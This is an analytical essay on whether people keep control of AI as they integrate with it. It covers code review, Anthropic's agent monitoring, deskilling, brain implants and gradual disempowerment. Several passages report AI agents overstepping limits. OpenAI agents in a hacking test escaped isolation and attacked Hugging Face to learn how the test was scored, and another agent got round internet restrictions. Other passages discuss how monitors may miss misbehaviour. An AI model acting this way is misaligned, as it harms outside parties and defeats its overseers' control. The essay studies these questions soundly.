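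The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, but reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and given little of it to the extra code. If we multiply the growth in pull requests by the share with a human review, the number reviewed by someone other than the author more than doubled, while the number seen only by the author grew much faster.

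This hasn't produced an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden decline, but not against slower harm, since these measures miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. Much of the old human review may also have been unnecessary. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools, so it can't show how common the pattern is. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June 2026 human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic too.

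The company as a whole now looks like an integrated system, because it couldn't maintain its output without the AI, and the AI still works on what the company's developers ask for. But in the 32 per cent of pull requests that no colleague reviews, AI has replaced the human reviewer rather than working alongside one. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Managers could do both without slowing most of the work.

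Anthropic has automated the supervision of its own agents even further. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Every action passes through a monitoring program before it takes effect, and the program blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious cases.

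These figures, again the company's own, are hard to interpret, because a monitor that blocks very little might be watching well-behaved agents or missing most of what it should catch. Planting errors, as Margondai and colleagues suggest for testing human reviewers, could show which is true. Business Today adds that the second system flags one or two records in every thousand. If this refers to the same 100,000, people on that escalation route see about one record in every one or two million. Engineers also look at the work of the agents they start, but Anthropic's knowledge of what its agents are doing now depends mostly on how good its monitoring software is.

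Monitoring also has to be quick, because damage can spread before anyone looks. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and people noticed and disclosed it only after a delay. During such a delay, being able to switch the agent off doesn't help, because nobody knows there is a reason to.

People outside these companies see even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to avoid helping other developers. METR used its right to tell readers about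 the removals. This disclosure helps, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't examine, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of that evidence.

### Seeing without the AI

The best-known evidence for deskilling in ordinary work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as she looks. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

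Before doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. If the rate fell because the doctors had grown used to AI, they came to depend on it within about three months, and some patients missed the benefit of an early diagnosis.

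Other things changed at the same time, though. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those that used AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before AI was introduced. This could mean that they had become less careful in every examination, or that something unrelated to skill had lowered detection throughout. An observational study like this one can't show which explanation is right. A stronger test would randomly assign some centres to start using AI later than others, then compare the unaided work of doctors in both groups over the same months.

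A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch what the AI misses could check fairly cheaply whether they still can, by measuring every few months how often they detect problems without the AI.

### Stopping the AI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 of them had still exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR believes the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

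This is the clearest case of AI behaving as a separate agent. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and no person was deciding each step. It fits very badly with the idea that AI has become part of its users' minds. Because the agents were in a hacking test, the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary office work would do anything similar. But Hugging Face was a company outside the test, so the harm was real.

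The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then temporarily shut down the computing service it used for training and restored it with extra restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. People could therefore stop the process once they knew about it, which counts against the claim that constraining AI from outside must fail. However, these constraints came at least a week after the attack ended, too late to protect Hugging Face.

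On 7 August OpenAI found early signs that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it imposed a second restriction, confining work on the model to more secure environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent. Because those other models were already using much more, their increase made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI concludes that when a company restricts one use of computing power, the power will flow to others. A rule meant to slow AI research would therefore have to cover computing power as well as individual models.

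OpenAI paused its work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In both accounts, the company used its power to stop, and it said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

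Such pauses probably become more disruptive as people rely more on AI. OpenAI's researchers were by then using agents every day, and a pause on tool use presumably took away some of those agents. A company can still stop a system its staff depend on, but doing so interrupts more of its own work, which gives its managers a stronger reason to wait for more evidence first.

Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is a press account of test results, so it doesn't show how the model would have behaved with customers. Still, the controls worked in a better order than they had in July. OpenAI found the problem while it could still keep the model from the public, so stopping meant giving up a product launch,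 and nobody outside the company had to discover the failure first.

All of these were decisions by one company about its own systems. In June, Anthropic had said that the world would benefit from being able to slow the development of the most advanced AI, or halt it for a while. Its co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that "all I have is a gas pedal" (Quartz, 2026). Taken literally, this was too pessimistic, since OpenAI paused part of its training the following month. But a company that pauses alone can't make its competitors pause, and it may fear that they will overtake it.

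By September the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace but did not agree on how to achieve it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for government regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. That figure gives no sign that anyone has slowed the company down, though the calls may have come too recently to affect it.

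### AI in ordinary firms and daily life

Most organisations are unlike OpenAI or Anthropic. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. That is fast for a business technology, but nearly four in five firms still said they did not use it. The figure measures how widely AI has spread but gives almost no evidence about who decides, because it counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements in the same way as a company that has rebuilt its code review around AI.

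The most detailed evidence about individual users concerns how AI makes them feel. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and July 2025, the researchers collected video diaries, interviewed people at home or at work, and sometimes joined participants in reviewing their recent chats. Most participants felt that AI had given them more agency, which the researchers defined as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. A flight attendant said it had helped her become a DJ. Koh, the father of an autistic child, hadn't known what to ask his son's clinicians and now felt able to judge their expertise.

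These feelings mattered more to people than whether the AI was reliable. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student who had received a false figure in investment advice said his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

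People can reasonably keep using something unreliable if it helps them overall and they check what it tells them. But the medical student did not notice the false figure until late in a long conversation. Feeling capable is also different from having control. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, and that people might be gaining confidence now while losing skills they will need later. Some participants shared this worry. One man, about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum, told himself to do it in his head because he was "getting dumb".

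How people used the AI depended a good deal on the rest of their lives. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with many friends, used it for administration and proofreading and saw it strictly as a tool. Angela, an American with several jobs and little support, called it her adviser and her "big sister", and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". Her dependence on it might count as integration, since she worked through many of her decisions with it, but she described it as another person in her life and not as a part of herself. Lila, who doubted her own abilities, kept revising work emails with a chatbot because she assumed it always wrote better than she could. She could have stopped using it at any time, but had trouble deciding that her own version was good enough.

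Google paid for the study and employs several of its authors. The participants were enthusiastic early users rather than a representative sample, and they mostly used chatbots, not agents. They reported on themselves, and interviews can't establish that the AI caused the changes people credited to it. Participants felt better able to run their own lives, but they generally did not feel any more able to influence the labour market, the government or AI itself. Google reported this second result even though it has an interest in finding that AI empowers people. Elsa, a German actor and writer, said "I can't stop it" and spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

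## Brain implants and the proposal to merge with AI

Some people who build AI share Elsa's view that nobody can stop it, and a few of them conclude that humans should merge with it through a brain-computer interface. This device links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. People can already integrate with AI without an implant, but these technologists see a much closer link as the way to keep control.

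### The argument for merging

The best-known proposal to merge with AI is *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman writes that superhuman AI is going to happen, and that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He would rather have "one team" whose members care about each other, so he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he describes, humans create digital intelligence and then fade away.

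Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, makes a similar but more technical case. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying that when humans became much cleverer than other primates, they pushed the rest into small habitats, and that AI might do the same to us. In a 2024 interview, which Fridman published as *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that people put out information so slowly that talking to one would feel to an AI like talking to a tree. He said that raising this output rate could "better align collective human will with AI", but that it was no panacea.

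Together, the two men's arguments have four premises:

1. AI will become far more capable than people.
2. The main thing holding people back is the slow link between brain and machine.
3. A faster link would let people keep up.
4. People who keep up with AI will keep control of it.

Neither man says much in defence of the fourth premise. Musk comes closest when he suggests that AI might need humans as a "source of will". In his account, the older, emotional parts of the brain produce desires, the more intelligent cortex works out how to satisfy them, and phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the same desires. AI could become part of that layer. This is a fair reply to the view that the most intelligent part of a system must be in charge. But the cortex and the emotional brain belong to one body and die together, whereas a company's AI would survive its user.

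*Humanity's Next Leap*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says it is hard to imagine people keeping their "collective grasp on the world" without a faster fusion of man and machine, and that this fusion may be the next stage of human evolution.

### What Altman and Merge Labs say now

Altman still expects a merge but now stresses that it will be gradual. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his 2025 statement that "the merge happens slowly". On 1 May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" rather than entities that replace them, according to *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026).

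Altman is also a co-founder, in a personal capacity, of Merge Labs, which announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as maximising "human ability, agency, and experience", and doesn't mention a conflict between species. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that such a device matters as much as human-level AI because it makes that AI "meaningful to us". This claim is easier to accept than Altman's in 2017, but it is about enriching people's lives, so someone could accept it without thinking that a merge would protect anyone.

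Merge Labs plans to detect neural activity using ultrasound and proteins that attach to neurons and strengthen the signal. It hopes to avoid implanting a device in brain tissue. Altman has said he wouldn't have anything implanted in his own head, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. Delivering the proteins would presumably require gene therapy. According to Core Memory, no existing therapy could spread widely enough across the brain, and an adult dose would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company is thinking "in decades rather than years".

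That timetable is a serious problem for the original argument. Torres notes that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all predict superintelligence within five years. If they are right, and Merge Labs is right about its own schedule, AI will outpace people long before the link is ready. Altman could answer that a merge doesn't require a device, since his 2017 post also counts becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as a merge. But friendship with a chatbot doesn't make the link any faster, so the second and third premises don't support that kind of merge.

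Other companies hope to move sooner. Bashkansky predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to AI by thinking, while wearing a headband (*Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, 2026). The futurist Ray Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, which is developing an interface that wouldn't need surgery (Oreskovic, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026). Neither the prediction nor the appointment is evidence that these devices will work.

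### What implants can do so far

The best clinical results come from people with paralysis, who have much more to gain than anyone else.

| System | Participants | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and cursor implant (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 56 words per minute in daily use; cursor at 2.9 bits per second | Over 99% of words in the best prompted tests |
| Typing implant (Brown University) | 2 | Up to 22 words per minute | 98.4% of words for the faster participant |
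| Neuralink (company figures) | 21 by January 2026 | Up to 40 words per minute; cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second for several people | Not given |

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates which sounds he is attempting, and a language model picks the most likely words. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced almost two million words.

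The two figures, 56 words per minute and over 99 per cent accuracy, come from different conditions. In prompted tests, Harrell's accuracy exceeded 99 per cent when he voiced the words, at about 31 words per minute. When he only mouthed them, which tired him less, he reached about 50 words per minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy. In daily use, 53 per cent of sentences came out exactly right, he corrected another 13 per cent, and 26 per cent were mostly right. He rated the sentences himself, strictly enough to mark one down for "cat" instead of "cats".

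In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, written with Card, Harrell says he can read to his daughter, who doesn't remember him speaking naturally. He writes that he can do everything an ordinary computer user does, "just slower". His wife has to plug him in each morning, and he would like a portable, wireless system.

Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a typing implant that reads attempted finger movements instead of speech. Its users calibrated it with as few as 30 sentences.

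Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) summarises the company's own figures. Some of the threads implanted in its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, pulled back from his brain, and Musk later said that 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working. The company says that after changes, signals improved in 18 of the next 20 people, and that its device has caused no serious harm. The implant reads the movements Arbaugh intends and turns them into cursor movements, so Vance overstates what it does in *The Merge*, a magazine article about Arbaugh, when he describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain".

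By November 2026 Neuralink had given implants to more than 30 people, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed the company to begin a larger trial, but the device is still experimental. Nobody seems to publish how many people have such implants from all makers, but the total is probably no more than a few hundred. Many more people have cochlear implants or electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease, but these don't let anyone operate a computer.

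Brain implants have improved, but much more slowly than Musk forecast. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that the best of three patients in a 2017 study reached 3.7 bits per second. One Neuralink participant has now passed 10. In 2024 Musk talked about reaching 100 or 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years.

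### Ten bits per second

The limits of human behaviour may explain why the best results are near 10 bits per second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very fast typist, for example, manages 120 words per minute, or about ten letters per second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found broadly similar rates for people playing video games, memorising packs of cards and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses, by contrast, take in roughly a billion bits per second.

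Tasks that hardly use the fingers don't go much faster than tasks that rely on them, so Zheng and Meister place the limit in the brain, which seems to deal with one thing at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second and that he could just use a telephone. By their method, Harrell's 56 words per minute come to about 5 bits per second. Neuralink's users also score near 10 bits per second in cursor tests, but those tests measure information differently, so the match may be a coincidence.

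A claim by another implant company, Paradromics, fits their view. Its *Clinical Study* reports a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second for the company's device. This measures how much information the device can collect, not how quickly a person can decide what to communicate. If the figure is right, the device is already about twenty times faster than the human behaviour it would have to transmit.

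Musk calculates that a person's output, averaged over a whole day, is less than one bit per second. He meant this to show how slow people are, but it is also some evidence against his argument, because it means that people leave the link they already have idle most of the time. Harrell did the same with his implant. At 56 words per minute, his two million words would have taken about 580 hours, or 15 per cent of the time he had the system on. He spent some of the rest controlling a cursor, but he also spent time listening, reading and thinking, which a faster implant wouldn't have shortened.

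The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object, in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), that the estimate leaves out the control of the body. Someone who trips and catches herself adjusts dozens of muscles in a fraction of a second, and counting those adjustments would make the total far higher. This is a good objection to the estimate as a description of the whole brain. It gives less support to the argument for merging with AI, because nobody could use the signals that keep a person upright to supervise an AI.

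A better reply for Musk rests on his claim that much of the brain's work is compressing rich ideas into a few words, which the listener has to unpack, and that a lot gets lost. An implant that read the idea before the brain compressed it might carry much more than speech does. But Harrell's implant reads attempted speech and Neuralink's reads intended movement, and no one has shown that an implant can pick up a complicated thought that its owner hasn't yet put into words. Musk also concedes that compressing an idea may help people find what matters in it.

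If a person supplies only about 10 bits per second, the rest of a faster stream of instructions has to come from somewhere else. In Bashkansky's picture of 2027, some of it comes from software. She briefly thinks about a lunch meeting while making coffee, and the software guesses, from that vague thought and what she tends to say, that she would want an updated chart for the meeting. It sets an AI agent to work without her asking. Even if the guess is good and she is grateful, the AI is then setting some of the goals. Harrell's system also guesses, but it shows him each sentence and lets him correct it.

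### What a healthy person would gain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people would gain little from implants that they couldn't get from devices outside the body. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection. The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Sending the brain more data wouldn't make people think faster unless the rest of the brain improved too.

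Musk and Merge Labs both address the risk. Musk would offer implants to healthy people only after thousands of patients had used them safely for years, and Merge Labs wants to avoid implants in brain tissue altogether. They say less about the benefit. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, argues that restoring and augmenting abilities "live on a continuum", so technology that restores a lost function will eventually create new ones. That may be true, but Harrell gained so much because ALS had taken nearly all his speech. Anyone who can talk normally would find the same implant slower than speaking.

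Bostrom also thought that each brain stores ideas in its own way, so a link would have to learn each user's encoding. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, the company transferred a decoding model from one participant to another with 99 per cent of its parameters unchanged, and the model outperformed the second person's existing decoder. Brains may therefore be more alike than Bostrom expected in how they represent movement, though they could still differ in how they represent ideas.

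### A channel into the brain

Even if implants became as fast as Musk hopes, they would only narrow the gap between people and AI. He imagines AI communicating at terabits per second, which would still be a million times faster than a person with a megabit link.

It is also unclear whether control requires speed. Telling a system to stop takes very few bits. People find it much harder to see what the system is doing, because their attention is limited. The code reviewers had this problem when they approved twice as many changes but commented on no more of them than before. A faster way to send comments wouldn't have helped them read the changes.

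Altman's 2017 post may contain the best evidence against the fourth premise. He argues that the merge has already begun because "our phones control us", social media determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. He adds that he became badly addicted to the internet. By his account, people have lost some control as they began to merge with machines.

A link that carries signals into the brain could make this worse. Musk calls Neuralink's device a "generalized input-output device" and says that triggering the right neuron could produce a particular scent. The implants that restore speech and cursor control read the brain, but Neuralink also wants to restore sight by stimulating it, and the founders of Merge Labs want an interface that handles both input and output. Whoever operated such a link could affect what a person perceives, and perhaps what she wants, without showing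 her anything she could question or, as with a screen, look away from. If the danger is an AI whose aims conflict with ours, giving it that access seems reckless. Merging with it wouldn't by itself put us in charge, just as the ancestors of mitochondria didn't gain control of the cells they became part of.

Proponents could reply that a link needn't carry signals both ways. Musk cares most about output, which a device that only reads the brain would provide. Harrell can also turn on a privacy mode in his system when he doesn't want the researchers to record him. These protections are sensible, but somebody has to design them, check them and prevent the company from removing them. A safe merge would therefore depend on the ordinary outside control that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

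### Who would survive, and who would own the result

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person would survive a complete merge with AI. In a 2019 article for the *Financial Times*, she adapted a story by Greg Egan in which everyone receives a device called a jewel at birth. The jewel learns to copy everything the brain does, and when the person grows up, surgeons remove the brain and leave the jewel in charge. Schneider argues that, since the brain and the jewel existed side by side for years, the surgery is more likely to kill the person than to move their mind into the jewel.

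The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a person could survive having her brain replaced one small part at a time. Asking her afterwards wouldn't settle the question, because a copy would also remember her childhood and insist that it was her. If Schneider is right, a complete merge would replace people with successors, and the people it was meant to protect would control nothing.

Schneider's objection doesn't apply to limited devices, and she doesn't claim that it does. Harrell's 256 electrodes record from a small area and leave the rest of his brain working as before. But such a modest device couldn't let him keep up with a superhuman AI, which is the purpose of the proposed merge. The closer a merge came to matching the AI's speed, the more of the thinking the machine would have to do, and the more Schneider's question would matter.

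Torres raises a different worry, about who would own the computers that housed digital minds and who would be allowed to join. Torres mainly criticizes uploading, which means copying a mind onto a computer. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love this. Torres distinguishes uploading from pacemakers and cochlear implants, which help people without turning them into something else, and is certain that the "tech oligarchs" would never let the public in.

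That prediction seems too confident. Musk describes Neuralink's purpose as a "democratization of intelligence" and expects hundreds of millions of people to have its implants within a couple of decades. Mikhail Shapiro of Merge Labs wants as many people as possible to use its technology. Even if we doubt their ideals, we can believe they want many users, since companies usually make more money by selling to more people.

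But even if everyone could buy an implant, one company could control the software in all of them. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that the company Second Sight had stopped supporting its artificial retinas, which more than 350 blind people had in their eyes. Patients whose implants failed might find nobody able to repair them. An uploaded person would be even more dependent, because her whole mind would run on a computer whose owner could switch her off.

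## Whether losing or keeping control follows from integration

Some writers propose merging with AI as a way to keep control. Others also think people and AI are growing together, but conclude that control is impossible or has to take a new form. At least five arguments connect integration with control. Stating each as premises and a conclusion makes it easier to see which step fails. The hospital described at the start, where software sorts the queue of X-rays and drafts the reports that a doctor approves, is a good test case.

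### What a person needs to be in control

Control has so far meant being able to set the goals of a process, see what it is doing, and change or stop it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give a fuller account. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and they think it has four requirements:

1. The person or group can set goals, and replace them when they fail.
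2. There is a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting.
3. There is enough capacity to deal with whatever the surroundings produce. A heating system that copes with mild weather but not with a blizzard lacks this capacity, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety.
4. The people and machines that do parts of the work have goals that fit the overall goal well enough.

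The last two requirements cover cases the others miss. If 300 drafts arrive during a shift and the doctor has time to check only 100 properly, she can set goals, see each scan and reject any draft, but she lacks the capacity to control the result. If the software's maker designed the queue to shorten the average wait, it could put quick, simple cases ahead of a very sick patient, and that goal would conflict with hers.

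Chin and colleagues also say we should always ask who is in control, and at what level. A shepherd with a dog controls a flock without directing each sheep, and a hospital may control its X-ray service fairly well even though no doctor controls the queue. By their definition, people lose control whenever they miss a train, so a loss of control is often trivial. Chin and colleagues therefore care most about whether people can recover from it.

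### One system, with nothing left to control

The most radical argument goes like this:

1. A doctor and an AI system that think together form one system.
2. Control is a relation between a controller and something outside it.
3. So the doctor has nothing to control.

Steve Watson, the Cambridge researcher who holds that people and AI are co-evolving, comes close to this view. According to the University of Cambridge article on his work, he sees AI as a system that develops by its own logic, as the law does. The law may eventually respond to public anger, but only by changing what counts as legal. In a 2025 paper that Chin and colleagues discuss, Watson and Brezovec say that outsiders can "perturb" such a system but never command it.

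The second premise is false, because the parts of a single system often control one another. Some cells in the pancreas release insulin, which lowers blood sugar, and others release glucagon, which raises it. Each hormone affects the release of the other, and together they keep blood sugar within a narrow range. Courts and parliaments belong to the same state, yet a court can strike down a law and a parliament can rewrite it. Chin and colleagues give the example of the Apollo programme, where the US government set the goal of putting a man on the moon and was also part of the system that achieved it, along with up to 400,000 workers.

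So even if the doctor and her software are one system, she can still correct a draft and the department can still change how the queue works. But that doesn't mean people will keep control. The pancreas regulates blood sugar without choosing the target level. A doctor could end up in a similar role, fixing small errors while the hospital's owners or the software company choose the system's goals.

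Watson and Brezovec would replace control with "attunement", or intervening in ways that a system can take up. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. A delivery company, for example, sets routes and pays bonuses without steering its trucks, and the parcels usually arrive. The disagreement is partly about the word "control", but without that word it would be difficult to describe the difference between a hospital that can get its software changed and one that can't.

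Watson's own example also suggests that control is possible. Developers restricted image generation to prevent abuse, and chatbots then began refusing reasonable requests on sensitive subjects. According to the article, he describes such refusals as AI "asserting its identity". A simpler explanation is that developers set a limit badly, and if so, they can change it.

### A stage that nobody can refuse

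A second argument relies on the idea of development:

1. AI is the next stage of human development.
2. Nobody can refuse a stage of development.
3. So attempts to refuse or control AI will fail.

Puberty is a weak comparison for the second premise, even though children can't refuse it. We know about puberty from watching many children, but human history has happened only once. The philosopher Karl Popper made this criticism of supposed laws of history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He wrote that someone who had seen only one caterpillar could not predict that it would turn into a butterfly. So-called laws of history are usually trends, which can stop when the conditions behind them change.

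Popper also argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover later. Anyone who could would already know it. Researchers might find a reliable way to make AI systems safe, or discover that their present methods stop working, and nobody can rule out either by appealing to stages of development.

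The argument from stages therefore fails in the hospital. Its managers bought the queue software, and they could have bought something else or nothing.

However, Popper did accept predictions about what will happen under stated conditions, and a better argument for inevitability takes that form. If hospitals, companies and armies that use more AI outperform those that use less, and the ones that fall behind lose money or power, then AI will spread for as long as they compete, even if most people would prefer it didn't. Chin and colleagues describe how automation adds to this pressure. It leads everyone to expect others to write and decide faster, and people then need more automation to keep up.

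This is a serious reply to Popper, but its first condition sometimes fails. In 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents and resolving queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. Klarna cut back on hiring, but according to Chin and colleagues, service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company began hiring people again. Better AI might have prevented this, but the case shows that a company can also hurt its competitive position by replacing people too soon.

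The other condition is that nobody changes the rules. A single hospital that insisted that a person read every scan might have longer waits and lose contracts. If a regulator required this everywhere, no hospital could get ahead by skipping it. Countries acted together when they banned the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, which Chin and colleagues cite as a case of humanity noticing a problem, deciding and acting. That was probably easier than restricting AI would be, because a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were available.

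A Chinese opinion essay by 观潮 (2026), *别只问AI会不会毁灭人类* ("Don't just ask whether AI will destroy humanity"), argues that people can decide whether a particular technology enters a particular setting, but can't return civilisation to the time before AI. A hospital can accept that there is no going back and still refuse to let software decide the order of its queue.

Erden (2025) goes further in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, writing that whether AI improves itself independently of people or under their guidance will be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability". But he is describing AI made of separate parts that experts could inspect, like well-organised software. He thinks today's neural networks aren't built this way and calls them inherently uncontrollable except in a statistical sense. That seems too strong, since a hospital can restrict or switch off a program it doesn't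 understand. Erden also doesn't explain why companies would choose the more comprehensible design if the opaque one sold better.

### Dependence without a revolt

People could lose control even if no AI system ever disobeyed anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the best-known statement of this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, money and cooperation.
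2. AI can increasingly supply what people now supply.
3. As institutions need people less, people have less power to influence them.
4. So people could lose control gradually, while every AI system did as its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues apply this to the economy, the state and culture. An employer has to offer conditions that workers will accept. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who may refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of the work, wages would make up a smaller share of the economy, and what ordinary people bought would have less effect on what companies produced. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated and content. AI would also write and select more of what people read, so ideas could spread with less appeal to people than they need now.

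These changes would reinforce each other. Companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby the government for weaker rules, and AI-written media could persuade voters to accept them. This would make it harder for people to use one institution to correct another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) stresses that no single agent or event would cause such a loss of control. It therefore suggests that much of the remedy would have to come after AI has entered society, for example by ensuring that people who lose their work can still meet their basic needs.

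*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds a step closer to the integration claim. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. Suppose the people in those teams increasingly adopt the AI's judgments, and the teams still win because they are faster. More and more important work would then reflect values that people working alone wouldn't have chosen, even though every team included a person. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes the same process in private life. As AI gives better advice, making your own decisions starts to look irrational, and institutions come to prefer the AI's decisions too.

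In the hospital, the mechanism would work through the doctors' bargaining power. A hospital that needs forty radiologists has to listen when they complain that the queue neglects patients in pain. If it needs only four, it can replace the ones who complain. The doctors still have the right to object, but their objections matter less. Lo and Zhao's model also suggests that very reliable AI makes it look wasteful to keep people who can manage without it.

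One good objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that people depend on electricity without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. In the hospital, that would mean that nobody could train new radiologists, switch to another supplier or change the law. The paper also notes that people can keep formal authority after losing real influence, so their still voting or signing reports doesn't prove that they still have control.

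*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped improving while it still needed doctors for difficult cases, the doctors would keep much of their bargaining power. It would be unwise to count on progress stopping, but the scenarios' conclusion depends on it continuing.

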